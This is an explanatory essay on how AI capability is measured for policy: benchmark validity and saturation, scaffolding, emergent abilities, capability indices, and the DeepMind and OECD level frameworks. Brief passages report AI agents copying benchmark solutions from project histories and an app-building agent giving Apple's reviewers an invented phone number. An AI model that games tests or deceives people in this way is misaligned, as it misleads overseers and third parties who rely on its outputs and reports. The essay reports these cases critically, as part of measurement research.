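# Qualitative milestones in AI capability and the choice of what to measure for policy

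## What an AI capability is and why governments try to measure it

A qualitative milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a point at which a system differs in kind from earlier ones, not only in its test scores. Examples would be a system that goes on learning after its release or one that works for days without supervision. Some researchers and public bodies describe progress this way, including the OECD, whose indicators sort AI systems into levels. Governments care about such milestones because they must decide when to act on AI and what to prepare for, and test scores have turned out to be a poor guide to either. But every milestone is a claim that some system can now do something, and it is not obvious what such a claim means or what would count as evidence for it.

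### What it means to say that a system "can" do something

The philosophy paper *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper gives the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin gets one vase right, that could be luck, so the test needs many vases. If he gets vases wrong in a badly lit room, the lighting may be at fault. Even a perfect record can mislead, because he may have seen these vases before and memorised their labels.

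The definition requires that, under some set of background conditions (a prompt, tools, settings), the model reliably succeeds across many versions of the task when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin keep "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume the model has a will. They test whether a model "tried" by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it was adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces "23 + 34". A model that a user has told to reply 57 to everything fails the first check, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. The evaluator discards such answers and counts successes among the rest.

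Capability is what an AI system can reliably do when set up and prompted properly. Performance is what it did on a particular test, which may understate its capability, as in the dark room, or overstate it, as with the memorised vases.

Because the definition requires success only under "some set of background conditions", reliable success under a single setup is enough to establish a capability, once the evaluator has ruled out memorisation. Failure under ten setups does not show that the capability is absent, because the model might succeed under an eleventh. Harding and Sharadin concede that the account has weaknesses. Nobody knows exactly how much rewording it takes to rule out a memorised answer, and the reliability required depends on the task. For something like producing hate speech, one success may already be worrying.

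### The rise and retirement of one benchmark

Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024, illustrates nearly all the ways a benchmark can succeed or fail. It contains 500 real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code, then writes a change to the code. Hidden tests check that the change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. The score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes.

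The benchmark SWE-bench Verified mostly measures small, clearly described repairs to well-known code, so a score of, say, 60% does not mean that a model can do 60% of a software engineer's work. Brand and Denain (2025) examined its tasks for the research group Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Annotators had judged that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks and more than four hours for only three. Nearly half the tasks came from a single project, the web framework Django. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after is called construct validity. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, since nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly.

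METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked validity in another way by asking four maintainers of three of the twelve projects to review 296 AI-written repairs, without telling them which came from a machine. METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests. Some of these failed to fix the bug or broke other code, and others were just badly written.

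That figure depends on a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. METR mixed in human-written repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled every result to that 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance counts as halfway to the human level. Without the baseline, the models would have looked much worse than they were. METR notes that the comparison is still uneven, because the human authors had usually revised their work after feedback, while each AI agent had one attempt. It therefore does not read the result as a limit on capability. Other baselines for this benchmark rest on less evidence. According to Brand and Denain, when METR had engineers do four of the tasks that annotators had labelled as taking 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

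By early 2026 the benchmark was close to saturation, the state in which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. The top score had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests looked for a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentions, so a perfectly good repair would fail. The arithmetic is instructive. About 82 of the 500 tasks were flawed, and if all the unaudited ones were sound, a system that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84%. The real ceiling was much nearer than 100%. (Brand and Denain had put the share of bad tasks at 5 to 10% less than a year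 before.)

Some models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce the original fixes or details of the task text from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

The successor did not last either. Scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after finding about 30% of the tasks broken. OpenAI's automated review found 27.4% of tasks broken, and its human reviewers found 34.1%. If the lower count is right, at least 8 percentage points of the 80.3% score came from broken tasks; if the higher count is right, at least 14 did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of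 popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' edit histories.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why this keeps happening. They write the power of one test item to tell leading systems apart as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the item, c is the capability of the leading systems, z is the item's exposure to memorisation or gaming (from 0 to 1), and φ is a function with a single peak at zero. An item works best when its difficulty matches the systems under test. As c rises, the easy items stop contributing and the useful signal moves into the hardest ones, which only scarce experts can write. The model seems right about the easy end. But it takes for granted that hard items are hard for good reasons,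 and on SWE-bench Verified most of the hard items that OpenAI audited were hard because someone had written a bad test.

### The model and the system around it

Strictly, a model is the trained network alone. People use a system, which combines the model with instructions, tools, a memory and a program that feeds results back to it. Engineers call that surrounding program a scaffold. The same model can score differently depending on the system around it. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised the score of Claude 3.7, a model from the company Anthropic, from 62.3% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and that switching between two scaffolds raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 23% to 33.2%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger gap from a forecasting study, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with little effort spent on the setup and 62.2% with a lot.

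Elicitation is the work of prompting, tooling and tuning a system to bring out the most it can do. Much depends on how much money is spent running the system. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models much larger budgets of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow, in some cases ten to a thousand times as many, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks in mathematics, expert knowledge, computer work and hacking. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test that keeps its old budget can miss more of the progress with each generation.

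One of the two main conditions was generous because the model received feedback after each attempt on whether its answer was correct. A programmer with a good set of tests can provide this feedback, and so can a hacker, who knows at once whether a break-in worked, but a user who needs the answer to an open question can't. Whether the generous score is the relevant one therefore depends on which use the evaluator is worried about.

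Getting the most out of each model conflicts with comparing models fairly. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran every model in the same plain scaffold, which is sensible for a ranking but wrong for finding out what a determined user could achieve with the best model. Harding and Sharadin treat the scaffold as part of the background conditions, though they allow that a sufficiently complex one makes a new model. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to record both what they tested and its operating context, including tools and token limits. That seems the minimum anyone should accept, because without it, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts it, a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

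### What officials need, and what a score gives them

These measurements matter outside computer science mainly because governments rely on them. On 30 October 2019, the AI Index, a project that gathers statistics about AI, brought more than 150 experts to Stanford University to discuss measurement. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) lists six problems raised at the meeting, from the definition of AI to the risks of deployed systems. Participants warned that work on a single dataset can overstate technical progress, and that progress is difficult to follow over long periods because researchers abandon easier datasets for harder ones. The economist Susan Athey asked for short-term measures that predict long-term outcomes, and compared them with the economic statistics that central bankers rely on.

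*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposes that governments measure AI routinely, as they measure inflation to steer the economy and traffic to plan roads. At the time, they mostly called in experts on AI after something had already surprised them. The paper recommends standing public teams that would give early warning, test whether products follow the rules, and make officials less dependent on what companies choose to disclose. Its best precedent is the work of the US standards agency NIST, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. The test was useful because it directly measured what officials needed to know. Clark worked at Anthropic by then, and the proposal limits governments to what an ordinary customer can obtain, which excludes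 any system a company has not released.

Officials can rarely answer a policy question, such as when to act, from a benchmark score alone. Some safety policies name a capability threshold in advance, an ability whose appearance is meant to trigger a safeguard. To apply such a threshold, an official needs to know the most a system can do, but a benchmark reports an average under one setup and one budget. If the score is low, the system may lack the capability, or the test may have elicited it poorly, and the official can't tell which from the score.

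Tests used for preparation need a link to events in the world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks are weak here because they favour tasks that are tidy, cheap and easy to grade. They instead told an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention when it couldn't find some credentials it had stored. It also gave Apple's reviewers an invented phone number. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether the review had finished; writing the app cost $25. App stores can use this result to prepare for a flood of machine-made submissions. However, a single success shows that the task is possible without showing how often an agent would complete it.

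It can also be hard to tell from benchmarks whether a company's claim is true. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% with a human baseline. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most of them a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than noise. The review stops at 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better, though SWE-Bench Pro is not an encouraging example.

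The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). They work at the European Commission's research centre but write in their own names. Their review of about 100 critical studies calls for benchmarks to be scrutinised as closely as the models they are meant to evaluate.

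Averaging the results of many imperfect tests removes their errors only when those errors are independent. SWE-bench Verified and its successor both drew their tasks from the history of software projects and inherited much the same faults, so an average of their scores would have been wrong in the same direction as each score alone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) rightly argues that the goal is a reliable estimate of capability, and that reliable benchmarks are only a means to it. An official is probably better served by a few tests of different kinds, each with a record of its setup, budget and human baseline.

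By late 2026 the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Claude agents have built a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and it can compile the core of the Linux operating system. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at about $20,000. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. METR's study of software maintainers includes no model newer than September 2025, so its acceptance rates are a poor guide to what the agents of late 2026 can do.

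## What makes a change in capability qualitative

People who call a change in AI "qualitative" can mean different things. Some mean a sudden jump in measured scores after years of slow improvement. Others mean that a system can do a new kind of task, one that no earlier system could do. Researchers who study the inside of a network may mean that the system reaches its answers by a different method, whether or not its scores change. Regulators may mean that an assumption behind a rule written for earlier systems no longer holds, so the rule no longer works.

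Any of these can happen without the others, as three fairly ordinary machines show.

### A calculator, a chess engine and a chatbot with a memory

A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but a clerk with enough paper could do the same sums. In the framework behind its AI indicators, the OECD calls this quantitatively superhuman performance, meaning that the machine exceeds people in speed, accuracy or the amount of data it covers but otherwise does things they can also do. Qualitatively superhuman performance would lie outside the range of human abilities. Future versions of the OECD's scales may include it.

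The line between a difference in kind and a difference in degree is less clear than it looks. The OECD groups calculators with microscopes and power tools as older machines that took people well past their natural limits. Yet no amount of effort lets a person see a bacterium without a microscope, whereas people can in principle do a calculator's arithmetic by hand. In practice, some calculations are far too long for that. A clerk working out a modern weather forecast by hand would not come close to finishing in a lifetime. Whether the machine is superior in kind or only in degree therefore depends on how much time the clerk is allowed.

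The OECD's distinction also compares machines with people, whereas a qualitative milestone compares a system with earlier systems. The pocket calculator was mostly smaller, faster and cheaper than the mechanical adding machine, but its low price was enough to undermine the assumption in arithmetic exams that a correct answer is a sign that the pupil can calculate. Once every pupil could own a calculator, schools had to keep calculators out of exams or set different questions.

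Chess engines play the same game people do, so they don't perform a new kind of task. Their record against the best players changed drastically, from losing to never losing, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, warns against inferring skill from that record. The best engines would not lose to a human in any number of games, but hardly anyone would conclude that they are infinitely better at chess. They don't lose largely because a person can win only if the engine makes a clear mistake, and they don't make clear mistakes. Programmers made a real change of method when they replaced hand-written rules for judging a position with trained neural networks, but engines were already beating everyone by then. Once an engine fitted on a phone, tournament organisers could no longer assume that a player's moves were the player's own.

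Suppose a company gives its chatbot a file for keeping notes between conversations. The network is unchanged, and its benchmark scores probably won't change either, because evaluators start each test with an empty file. But the chatbot can now continue a project over several days, which is a new kind of task for it. The file may also have broken an assumption behind much safety practice, that a test before release covers whatever the product can do afterwards. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that testing before release "fails to bound capabilities" if AI can improve through repeated attempts. A memory that only stores the user's name doesn't break the assumption. It fails only if practice makes the system better at something that testers thought they had ruled out, and Epoch AI had seen little learning of that kind in its experiments with a board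 game by August 2026.

For policy, the failure of an assumption is probably the most useful of these meanings. Such a failure shows officials directly that something has to change, whether the cause was a new method or just a lower price. But this meaning depends on the rules as much as on the AI system. If chatbots began to learn after release, no assumption would fail in a country that had never relied on testing before release. The other meanings describe the systems themselves, so researchers have to study those to predict such a failure.

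### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known claim that AI changes in kind as it grows comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which Wei and colleagues published in June 2022. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across several sciences, quotes their definition: "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". They cited the physicist Philip Anderson's article "More is Different" and called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. To find such abilities, they put a few worked examples into the prompt and looked for tasks on which models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and much better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation among the examples. Many readers thought the finding made forecasting harder, since tests on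 small models would not show what a large one could do.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and earns a point only if all five digits are right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it scores about 3%. At 80% it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Its accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

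The textbook-style treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts this in general form. Let Z be a continuous measure of how well a model of size s does, and τ the pass mark. A pass-or-fail benchmark reports

A(s) = P(Z > τ)

that is, the probability that the model clears the pass mark. Z can rise smoothly with s while A goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a short range of sizes. When Schaeffer and colleagues redrew the published curves with continuous measures, such as the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, most of the jumps disappeared. They did allow that some might be genuine, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), and they encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

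Continuous measures can help forecast performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 25 sets of training data in which such measures made five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable from training runs that used 0.01% of the target computing power. On those benchmarks, at least, a sudden rise can be anticipated.

The 2022 and 2023 papers compared finished models of different sizes, while much of the later work follows a single model through its training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of small open language models with snapshots saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with ten training runs of each size that started from different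 random values. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared in the prompt. The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct next number. This measure is continuous, so the objection about scoring rules doesn't apply. The probability stayed very low and then jumped between one snapshot and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. In some runs of the smaller models, it never happened.

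They then looked at the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of the text the model draws on. Around the jump, certain heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to following a clear pattern. One attended to the previous item, and another found the item to copy. To test whether these patterns caused the jump, they copied the patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the snapshot after the jump into the snapshot before it. The earlier model then gained most of the missing performance. In a separate artificial task, a model given the right pattern from the start learned smoothly and almost at once, without the usual long plateau.

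That is good evidence that a break in a curve and a new way of working can appear together. But it comes from models that are tiny by 2026 standards, and from tests on one prompt at a time. "Abrupt" also needs qualifying, because for most of training the snapshots are 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000.

Other studies have found similar changes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. These models' ability to use earlier text more than doubled as they formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that two measures of the internal state of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters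 jumped together between training steps 256 and 512.

Those are very early steps, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives a reason for caution about them. A model's output depends both on what its inner layers compute and on the readout, the last stage, which turns the result into words. The readout changes most in the same early period when researchers think many transitions happen. A model may therefore represent a distinction for some time before it can express it, in which case even a continuous score will rise when only the readout has improved. The experiment with inserted attention patterns seems to avoid this problem, since the earlier snapshot kept its own readout and still improved.

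Chance plays a larger part than either side of the original dispute allowed for. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of a model at each size, with different random seeds, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had practised on. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, with little in between. By choosing which seeds to plot, the researchers could produce a smooth curve or a sudden leap from the same experiment. Baherwani and colleagues add that larger models land in the good cluster more often. The average over many runs can then rise gently even though each run either acquires the ability or doesn't. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once would see a single draw, and might report a breakthrough where a second run would have failed. (Nobody has tested this at the largest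 scale, for obvious reasons of cost.)

On the 2022 claim, the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all of them, and that nobody yet knows in general which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the mechanism. Schaeffer and colleagues seem right about many of the original curves, but they did not show that AI never changes abruptly. The word "emergent" is also now used more loosely. As *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes, some studies call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it, and such an ability can develop gradually.

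### How a small gain per step becomes a large one

Simple arithmetic resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. If mistakes are independent, the system completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step (p) | 10-step task | 100-step task | Length at which success falls to 50% |
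|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Between the last two rows, success per step rises by less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps. Yet the system goes from usually failing the 100-step task to usually finishing it. The 50% length is ln 0.5 / ln p, or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so a system that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks about ten times as long. METR's time horizon is a similar measure of length, expressed in hours of skilled human work.

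A gradual improvement can therefore bring a new kind of task within reach without an abrupt change in any part of the machine. This also limits what follows from the argument about scoring rules. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless. If people need the whole answer, the all-or-nothing score measures what they care about, and a leap in that score is a real leap in usefulness. But the leap need not be a surprise, because an evaluator who measures p can predict it well before any machine completes the long task.

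Real agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. A system that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but corrects nine out of ten of them is left with one uncorrected mistake per thousand steps, so it has the same success rates as a system that makes a tenth as many mistakes and corrects none. Self-correction is arguably a new way of working and greater accuracy is not, but no one could use the table to tell the two systems apart. Mistakes are also not independent in practice. If they are concentrated in certain tasks, the system will complete more long tasks than pⁿ predicts.

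### Whether capability has a scale

All talk of leaps and breaks takes for granted that the vertical axis of the graph means something. The most ambitious attempt to supply such an axis is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. (Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped to write it, but Epoch AI owns the index.) The method assumes that

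score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare models that never took the same test.

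On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1 unit, compared with 0.6 for the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that jump feel smaller, or that sparse data on the older models distorted the index. But it may also be that calling one jump larger than the other has no definite meaning here.

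The problem is that the measured size of a gain depends on the shape chosen for σ. On a benchmark with α = 1, a model gains one unit of capability by going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. These gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points count as equal because the S-curve flattens towards the top. If the S-curve is replaced with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, the first gain is about three times the last. Ho and colleagues tried this replacement and found that it fitted the data just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the S-curve.

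One can go further without changing a single prediction. Write A for e raised to the power C, and B for e raised to the power D. The formula becomes

score = Aᵅ / (Aᵅ + Bᵅ)

and it gives the same score for every model on every benchmark. But steady growth of 0.55 units a year in C is growth by a factor of 1.73 a year in A, so the same facts now show an exponential. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.6 times the previous one when measured in C, and it is 3.7 times the previous one when measured in A. If one takes the logarithm of the three C values instead, the two jumps are about equal. No benchmark result could settle which version is right.

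Lewis builds a general argument on this point, which goes roughly as follows.

1. To say that progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger leap than another, one needs an interval scale, on which a unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. "Twice as capable" needs a true zero as well.
2. Benchmark scores give an order and no more. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not 50% better.
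3. An index made from many benchmarks gets its intervals from the curve that its designers assume, and from the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.
4. The data do not single out those assumptions, and without them only the order of the models remains.
5. People design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so a bend in the trend may come from the tests.
6. Even a perfect scale of success at answering questions would measure just that, and its relation to capability in the wider sense could take any rising shape.

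So there is, at present, no interval scale of AI capability, and claims about the size or pace of gains have no firm footing.

The claim about the assumed curve looks secure, given how well the straight line did. The suspicion about the tests is weaker. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved about 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before. Lewis observes that models trained to reason at length arrived at about the same time as many new reasoning benchmarks, and that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. If the new tests were especially sensitive to the new models' strengths, progress would seem to accelerate. Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive. The last premise raises the problem of construct validity again. It is hard to refute, but psychologists face the same problem and continue to measure.

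According to Epoch AI, the index's zero and unit are arbitrary, and the current version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI maintains that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means faster or slower progress. Other things people care about need not change linearly with the index.

Defenders of the index can cite its stability when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random a hundred times: the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. *Frontier Lag* also finds a correlation of 0.934 between the index and Arena Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers. *Position* (2025) argues that reporting a plain average requires an assumption too, namely that every question is equally informative about capability. To remove the doubling of pace,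 a critic needs a scale on which each unit above the level of early 2024 is worth only half as much as a unit below it. Such a scale is possible but needs a justification, and the only one offered so far is the sharper benchmarks.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a measure with no information about the size of gains would pass nearly the same tests. Lewis replaced the index values with the models' ranks, which discards the intervals between them, and the ranks still correlated with the index at about 0.97. Epoch AI lists why benchmark scores rise together among its open questions. There may be a general factor, as there seems to be in human intelligence, or companies may work on every subject before each release.

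The index is trustworthy for ranking models, but it can't support a statement like "this leap was 1.6 times the last one". It is also useful as a warning that progress may have accelerated, though each warning should be checked, because the detection method reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

One researcher has tried to build a scale with a true zero. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives models the start of a sequence and asks them to continue it. An example is "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which follows the Mediterranean coast clockwise. The difficulty of an item comes from the cheapest description that produces the right continuation:

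difficulty = min over descriptions p of (cost of p in bits + log₂ of the steps needed to run it)

A small language model serves as the reference machine that measures the descriptions in bits and runs them, so a phrase to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. In theory, each additional bit doubles the search a solver would need. The difficulty of an item is therefore known before any model attempts it, without assuming a curve. Across twelve models, harder items got fewer correct answers, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

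This answers the complaint that benchmarks only measure models against each other, but it does less to address the complaint about meaning. The number of bits depends on the choice of reference machine, and continuing sequences is only a small part of what AI does. Each additional bit also doubles the search, so we still have to choose between counting bits, which gives a straight line, and counting search, which gives an exponential.

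### What is left for ordered levels

If the order of gains is certain but their size is not, ordered levels seem the natural choice. The step from level 2 to level 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, so the argument about intervals does not apply. It also does not apply to two of the meanings of "qualitative", whether a system can do a new kind of task and whether it has broken an assumption in the rules. These are yes-or-no questions, and stretching the axis of a graph does not change the answers. A bend in a curve, however, can be straightened by the right stretching. A true gap, with no systems in between, would survive any continuous stretching, but with only a few models released each year, it is hard to tell a gap from a steep slope.

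Capability levels still need fixed reference points. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares the problem with temperature, where the freezing and boiling of water served this purpose. A described level can serve as a reference point only if different raters would assign the same system to it. People who measure the boiling point of water at the same pressure get the same result, but it is not obvious that raters would agree on whether a system "solves complex problems".

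A single scale also cannot correctly rank systems that have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. The OECD avoids part of the problem by using nine scales, one for each broad ability. But most of those scales combine several dimensions, and a system may be far along one dimension and at the start of another.

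Even a sound scale of capability levels does not measure how fast AI is progressing, because the steps between levels need not be equal. An official who reports that AI has risen two levels in three years, or who averages levels across abilities, is treating those steps as equal.

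## Frameworks that sort AI systems by level or by cognitive profile

An ordered scale needs a description of each level and a rule for deciding which level a system has reached. The best-known scales come from Google DeepMind and the OECD. Other researchers prefer a cognitive profile, which gives a separate score for each mental ability instead of a single total. Most of these frameworks are attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Nearly all of them measure AI systems against human ability.

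### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In 2023 some researchers already called chatbots AGI, while others thought a machine should first have to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI and concluded that a series of levels would be more useful than a single threshold. They took the idea from the car industry's levels of self-driving.

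"Levels of AGI" rates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) separately from generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers). Generality has only two values, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
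| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so an evaluator would compare a system's written English with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To rate a general system, the evaluator finds its percentile on each of many tasks and takes the level it reaches on most of them. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, so they were classed as Emerging AGI overall.

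Nobody can apply the rule strictly, because Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks. They also declined to say what share of them a system must pass, beyond guessing that it would be very high and probably less than 100%. They do offer a test for ruling a system out, which is to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. Their own examples are loose. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the rule calls for the 90th percentile of people who can draw, which is a much higher bar. (They call the placements approximate.)

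Later critics found other gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with making generality explicit, but objects that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels. A company whose own products are on the scale can therefore revise it at its discretion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, object to treating generality as a yes-or-no property. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they use five levels of generality based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. They seem right, since a system that matched experts in law, medicine and programming but couldn't follow a film would fit neither of the framework's two columns well.

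Autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction or approval, has its own six levels. At level 0, people do everything themselves. AI is a tool at level 1, a consultant that does substantial work when asked at level 2, an equal collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads while a person gives feedback at level 4, and a fully autonomous agent at level 5. Morris and colleagues write that capability "unlocks" these levels but does not determine which one people use. For example, a driving examiner may want a car with no automation, however good self-driving software has become.

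Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to require at least Virtuoso AGI. The agent that published an iPhone app for Kapoor and colleagues came close to full autonomy on that task, though few people would have called its underlying model a virtuoso at most things. The framework from Morris and colleagues partly accounts for this, because it allows uneven systems more autonomy on the tasks they are good at. It also assumes that a level 5 agent would act in line with its users' wishes and consult them when needed. An agent that gives Apple's reviewers an invented phone number doesn't meet that condition. A company can still grant an agent full autonomy before it meets the condition, which is a good reason to keep the scales for capability and autonomy separate.

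### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD designed its indicators for a different audience, officials who need to understand AI but can't interpret test results. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked on them, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, at the end of a five-year process. The OECD published a beta version on 3 June 2025, leaving out a draft scale for consciousness.

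Each of the nine scales has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The steps between them are supposed to be differences in kind. A rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Where good tests exist the experts used them, and elsewhere they relied on judgement, so the basis of the ratings varies a great deal:

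| Scale | Rating, November 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | about 3 | benchmarks for half of some 40 types of language task |
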